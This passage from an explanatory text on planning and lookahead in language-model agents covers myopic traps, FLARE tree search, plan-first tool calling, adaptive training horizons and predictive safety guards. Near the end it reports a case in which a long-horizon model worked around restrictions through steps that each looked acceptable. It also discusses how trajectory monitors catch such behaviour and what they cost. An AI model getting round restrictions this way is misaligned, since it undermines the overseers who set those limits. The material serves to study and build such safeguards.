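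Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, therefore treat step-by-step reasoning as a myopic rule that picks the action with the highest local score $\hat u(s,a)$, such as how plausible the action looks as a next step. They prove that this rule can lose any amount of reward. If action $a$ scores higher than action $b$ in some state, then for any $M$ one can build an environment where $a$ leads to no reward and $b$ leads to a reward of $M$ one step later.

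Beam search can still have this problem. It keeps the $B$ partial plans with the highest total local scores, so $B+1$ dead ends that score higher than the only good plan are enough to displace it. In the example, a planner that simulates one step beyond the first action finds the reward.

These proofs choose the environment after fixing the score, so they would defeat any fixed value estimate, including a well-trained one. In a given environment, an agent whose local score equals $Q^*$ acts optimally without any search. The theorems therefore show that local scores offer no guarantee, but not how often they mislead real models. Short lookahead has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent looking $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps can lose at least

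$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest single reward. With 20 steps and a lookahead of 3, that is four times the largest reward.

### How FLARE looks ahead

To see how often this happens in practice, Wang and colleagues tested agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between people, places and other things. The agent starts from something named in the question and follows links to the answer. For example, to find which team a player's brother coaches, the agent should follow the link "sibling" first. The link "team" looks relevant but leads to the player's own team.

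The researchers call a choice a myopic trap if it has one of the best local scores but makes the answer unreachable or much further away. All the methods performed equally well when forced to start with a correct action, and all failed when forced to start with a trap.

Their own method, FLARE, uses the same language model to propose actions and to judge where they lead. For each decision, it works as follows:

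1. The model proposes up to 8 actions in each state that the search expands.
2. Tree search runs 16 simulations, each up to 3 steps deep.
3. The model scores whole simulated trajectories by comparing them with one another. If a new trajectory closely resembles one in memory, FLARE reuses the old score. The memory holds up to 200 trajectories.
4. FLARE averages the scores for each action, as in the backup step of ordinary tree search. The paper calls this value propagation.
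5. The agent carries out only the best first action, then searches again from the new state.

The table gives accuracy on three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two agent designs. The last two columns combine results from all three sets.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
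| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps even more often than the one-step method, because it ranks plans by the same local scores. With FLARE, the smaller Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, beat a GPT-4o agent that chose one step at a time in five of six comparisons.

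With this small Llama model, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average and answered 74.9 percent of questions correctly. Without the limit on candidate actions, accuracy fell to 69.5 percent, and the search needed 61,000 tokens to make up the loss. Without the memory, the search needed 34,000 tokens to reach nearly the same accuracy. The one-step method used the fewest tokens, but a larger budget hardly improved its accuracy.

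FLARE had favourable conditions in these tests. The harness had exact information about where every link led, so the model never had to predict a result, and 32 model calls per decision were enough. The researchers also made sure that the part of the graph open to the agent contained a path to the answer.

They also tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household where some plausible actions make a task impossible to finish. Over 200 tasks, a standard step-by-step agent succeeded in 61.3 percent, tree search that committed to its whole plan in 73.5 percent, and FLARE in 77.8 percent. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning that reasoned in text reached 77.4 percent, less than one task behind FLARE. As with the robot's stored values, training beforehand can replace much of the search an agent would otherwise do while acting.

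### When one written plan is enough

Writing a full plan first can also match choosing one step at a time, with much less computation. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks that require several tool calls to look up and combine data. In one condition, the model chose each tool call after seeing the previous result. In the other, it wrote the whole plan first and replanned only when a tool call failed. Prompts, tools and worked examples were otherwise the same.

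In 17 of the 20 combinations of four models and five sets of questions, the two methods were within 4 percentage points of each other. Choosing one call at a time took 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens. The table shows two typical results and two of the three exceptions.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, one call at a time | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, one call at a time |
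|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5% | 72.6% | 14,534 | 29,142 |
| GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

The saving was largest on KQA Pro, where the agent had 27 tools and had to reread all their descriptions at every call. Full plans saved output tokens only with GPT-5-mini, which otherwise reasoned at length before every call. The other three models wrote more when they planned everything at once. Output was a small share of the total in every case.

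Questions that needed longer chains of tool calls were harder for both methods, and choosing one call at a time gave no general advantage on these questions. It also didn't help consistently when the researchers made the tools less tolerant of imprecise requests. With Gemini-3-Flash it made results worse, because the agent often repeated a failed call unchanged. On GrailQA, the agent repeated a call in 29.3 percent of tasks when it chose one call at a time and in 1.9 percent when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write the rest of the plan makes the model reconsider its approach, but they did not test this explanation separately.

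### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Neither study found a general advantage in choosing one call at a time. Both used questions from WebQSP and GrailQA, but they differ on how much computation an agent needs to outperform that approach. Several features of the tasks could explain the difference.

The most important difference between the studies is probably whether the agent can work out the path from the question. Otani and colleagues gave the model descriptions of its tools and ten worked examples similar to the question, so it could often write the right sequence of calls before seeing any data. In their main tests, a separate program also corrected imprecise names. The agents in the FLARE study had to choose among links whose usefulness became clear only later in the path.

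Mistakes were also easier to notice in the tool-calling study. A wrong call often returned nothing, which triggered a new plan, and the agent could retry up to eight times. But a myopic trap in a knowledge graph returns a valid result, so a planner that replans only after an error may follow it to the end. The tool calls also only read data, so a failed attempt used tokens but changed nothing, whereas in ALFWorld one wrong action can make success impossible.

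These explanations are still guesses, because neither study tested the other's method. FLARE might do no better on the tool-calling tasks than a full plan with replanning. The explanations suggest that the rebooking agent should write a full plan to find free slots, where a mistake is easy to correct, and simulate the consequences before it messages 200 patients.

### Adapting the horizon during training

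Developers can also save computation by limiting how many actions an agent may take per attempt during training. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the interaction horizon. It is separate from the number of steps the agent simulates before it acts.

They first trained agents with fixed action limits. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, raising the limit from 10 to 30 actions increased a 7-billion-parameter model's score from about 17 to 60 percent, counting the best of eight attempts. Limits between 30 and 60 gave about the same result, although longer attempts used more tokens. On a set of function-calling tasks, scores leveled off at a limit of about 20 actions.

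Elastic Horizon adjusts the limit $K$ to the agent's recent successes. It takes the length $L_{90}$ that 90 percent of recent successful attempts did not exceed, adds 10 actions so that the agent can try harder tasks, and moves the limit a tenth of the way towards the result:

$$K_{\text{new}} = 0.9K + 0.1(L_{90} + 10).$$

If the limit is 50 and $L_{90}$ is 22, the next limit is 48.2.

In the middle of training on AppWorld, when the fixed-limit agent used the most tokens, this approach used 25 percent fewer per training step than that agent. Near the end, it used 11 percent fewer than the alternative that used the most tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a 50 percent success rate with 28 percent fewer tokens in total. The final agents also had higher average success rates than those trained with fixed or steadily rising limits.

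Zhang and colleagues note that tokens are only a rough measure of training time. The method also needs some successful attempts before it can adjust the limit, and it applies the same limit to easy and hard tasks.

### What makes simulation hard

The robot has five actions, but a language-model agent can write any message or command. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token messages. The agent therefore has to simulate only a few actions that the model proposes, and search cannot find a good action that the model never proposes. For example, if the model doesn't propose asking another hospital for help, the rebooking agent won't find that option by searching its own calendar more deeply.

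Predicting the results of actions is also harder than following links in a database. The agent needs a world model, often another language model, to predict what a tool will return or how a patient will react. If each prediction is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a three-step prediction is right 73 percent of the time and a ten-step prediction 35 percent.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well seven models predicted risky actions in recorded trajectories. Several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high when a model misses risky actions because most actions are harmless. If 5 out of 100 actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95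 percent accurate but detects none of the risky ones.

The agent could avoid prediction by trying an action to see what happens, but it can't take back a message once a patient has read it. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, lets the agent test changes to files or bookings safely. The copy doesn't include the patients, so it can't show who would miss work or go without treatment because of a new date.

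### Checking actions and checking sequences

Suppose the hospital forbids the agent to postpone any patient's appointment twice. As with the robot's rule about waiting, checking only the current action is not enough, but state augmentation solves this with little computation. The harness counts each patient's postponements, and an ordinary program checks the count before every change without calling a language model.

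Other harmful sequences are harder to anticipate. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each action can look routine, but together the actions expose confidential data. The paper also describes two systems from 2025 that look beyond the current action. ShieldAgent checks trajectories against rules about the order of events, much like the shields for robots. ProbGuard estimates the probability of a later violation from safety states that people define by hand.

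DreamGuard instead trains a small neural network that summarises the trajectory so far in a memory of fixed size. Before each action, the network estimates the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over earlier steps. In training, a step $n$ actions before the first hazardous one has the target risk

$$e^{-(n-1)/\rho}$$

up to a fixed distance, where $\rho$ controls how quickly the target falls. With $\rho = 2$, moving the file just before the link has a target of 1, and finding it one step earlier has a target of 0.61. The system lets the action through, holds it or blocks it, depending on the two estimates.

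Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of unsafe long trajectories. Each check took an average of 25 milliseconds, which would fit within even the hospital robot's limit. But a guard that stopped every agent at its first step would score 100 percent on early intervention, so the 96.3 percent figure means little without a measure of how much useful work the agents can still do. In a test with running agents, DreamGuard preserved 90.38 percent of task utility and reached a safety rate of 72.92 percent, which left more than a quarter of the cases unsafe.

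Checks that use a large language model to predict consequences take much more computation. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents that had to pass a predictive check before acting. The table lists the result for agents without predictions first, then the result for agents with the mandatory check. The safety score measures how well an agent respects limits on tools, resources and information. Safe success is the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed and that were confirmed safe.

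| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The mandatory check improved safety for every model on digital tasks, but only for Gemini on household tasks. It multiplied token use by 6.31 on digital tasks, from about 135,000 to about 850,000 per task, and by 3.15 on household tasks. Optional predictions lowered the safety score on digital tasks for two of the four models. In one recorded case, the agent acted without checking further because the predicted risk was zero.

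The improvement also didn't depend on accurate predictions. When the researchers replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that accomplishes little has fewer chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that a guard detects danger.

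With a sandbox that showed the actual result of each proposed action, Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the trajectory. A one-step check prevents these later violations only if it also detects ethical dead ends.

A monitor can also review the actions an agent has already taken. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can stop the session until the user reviews it. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions.

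OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, though the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The post gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or computational overhead, but OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

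The overhead of monitoring an agent could matter. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and each adds 300 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads each action once processes 300,000 tokens, but one that rereads the whole trajectory after every action processes about 150 million. Rereading it only after every 50 actions reduces the total to about 3 million, but the agent can then take up to 50 actions before the monitor reads the first.
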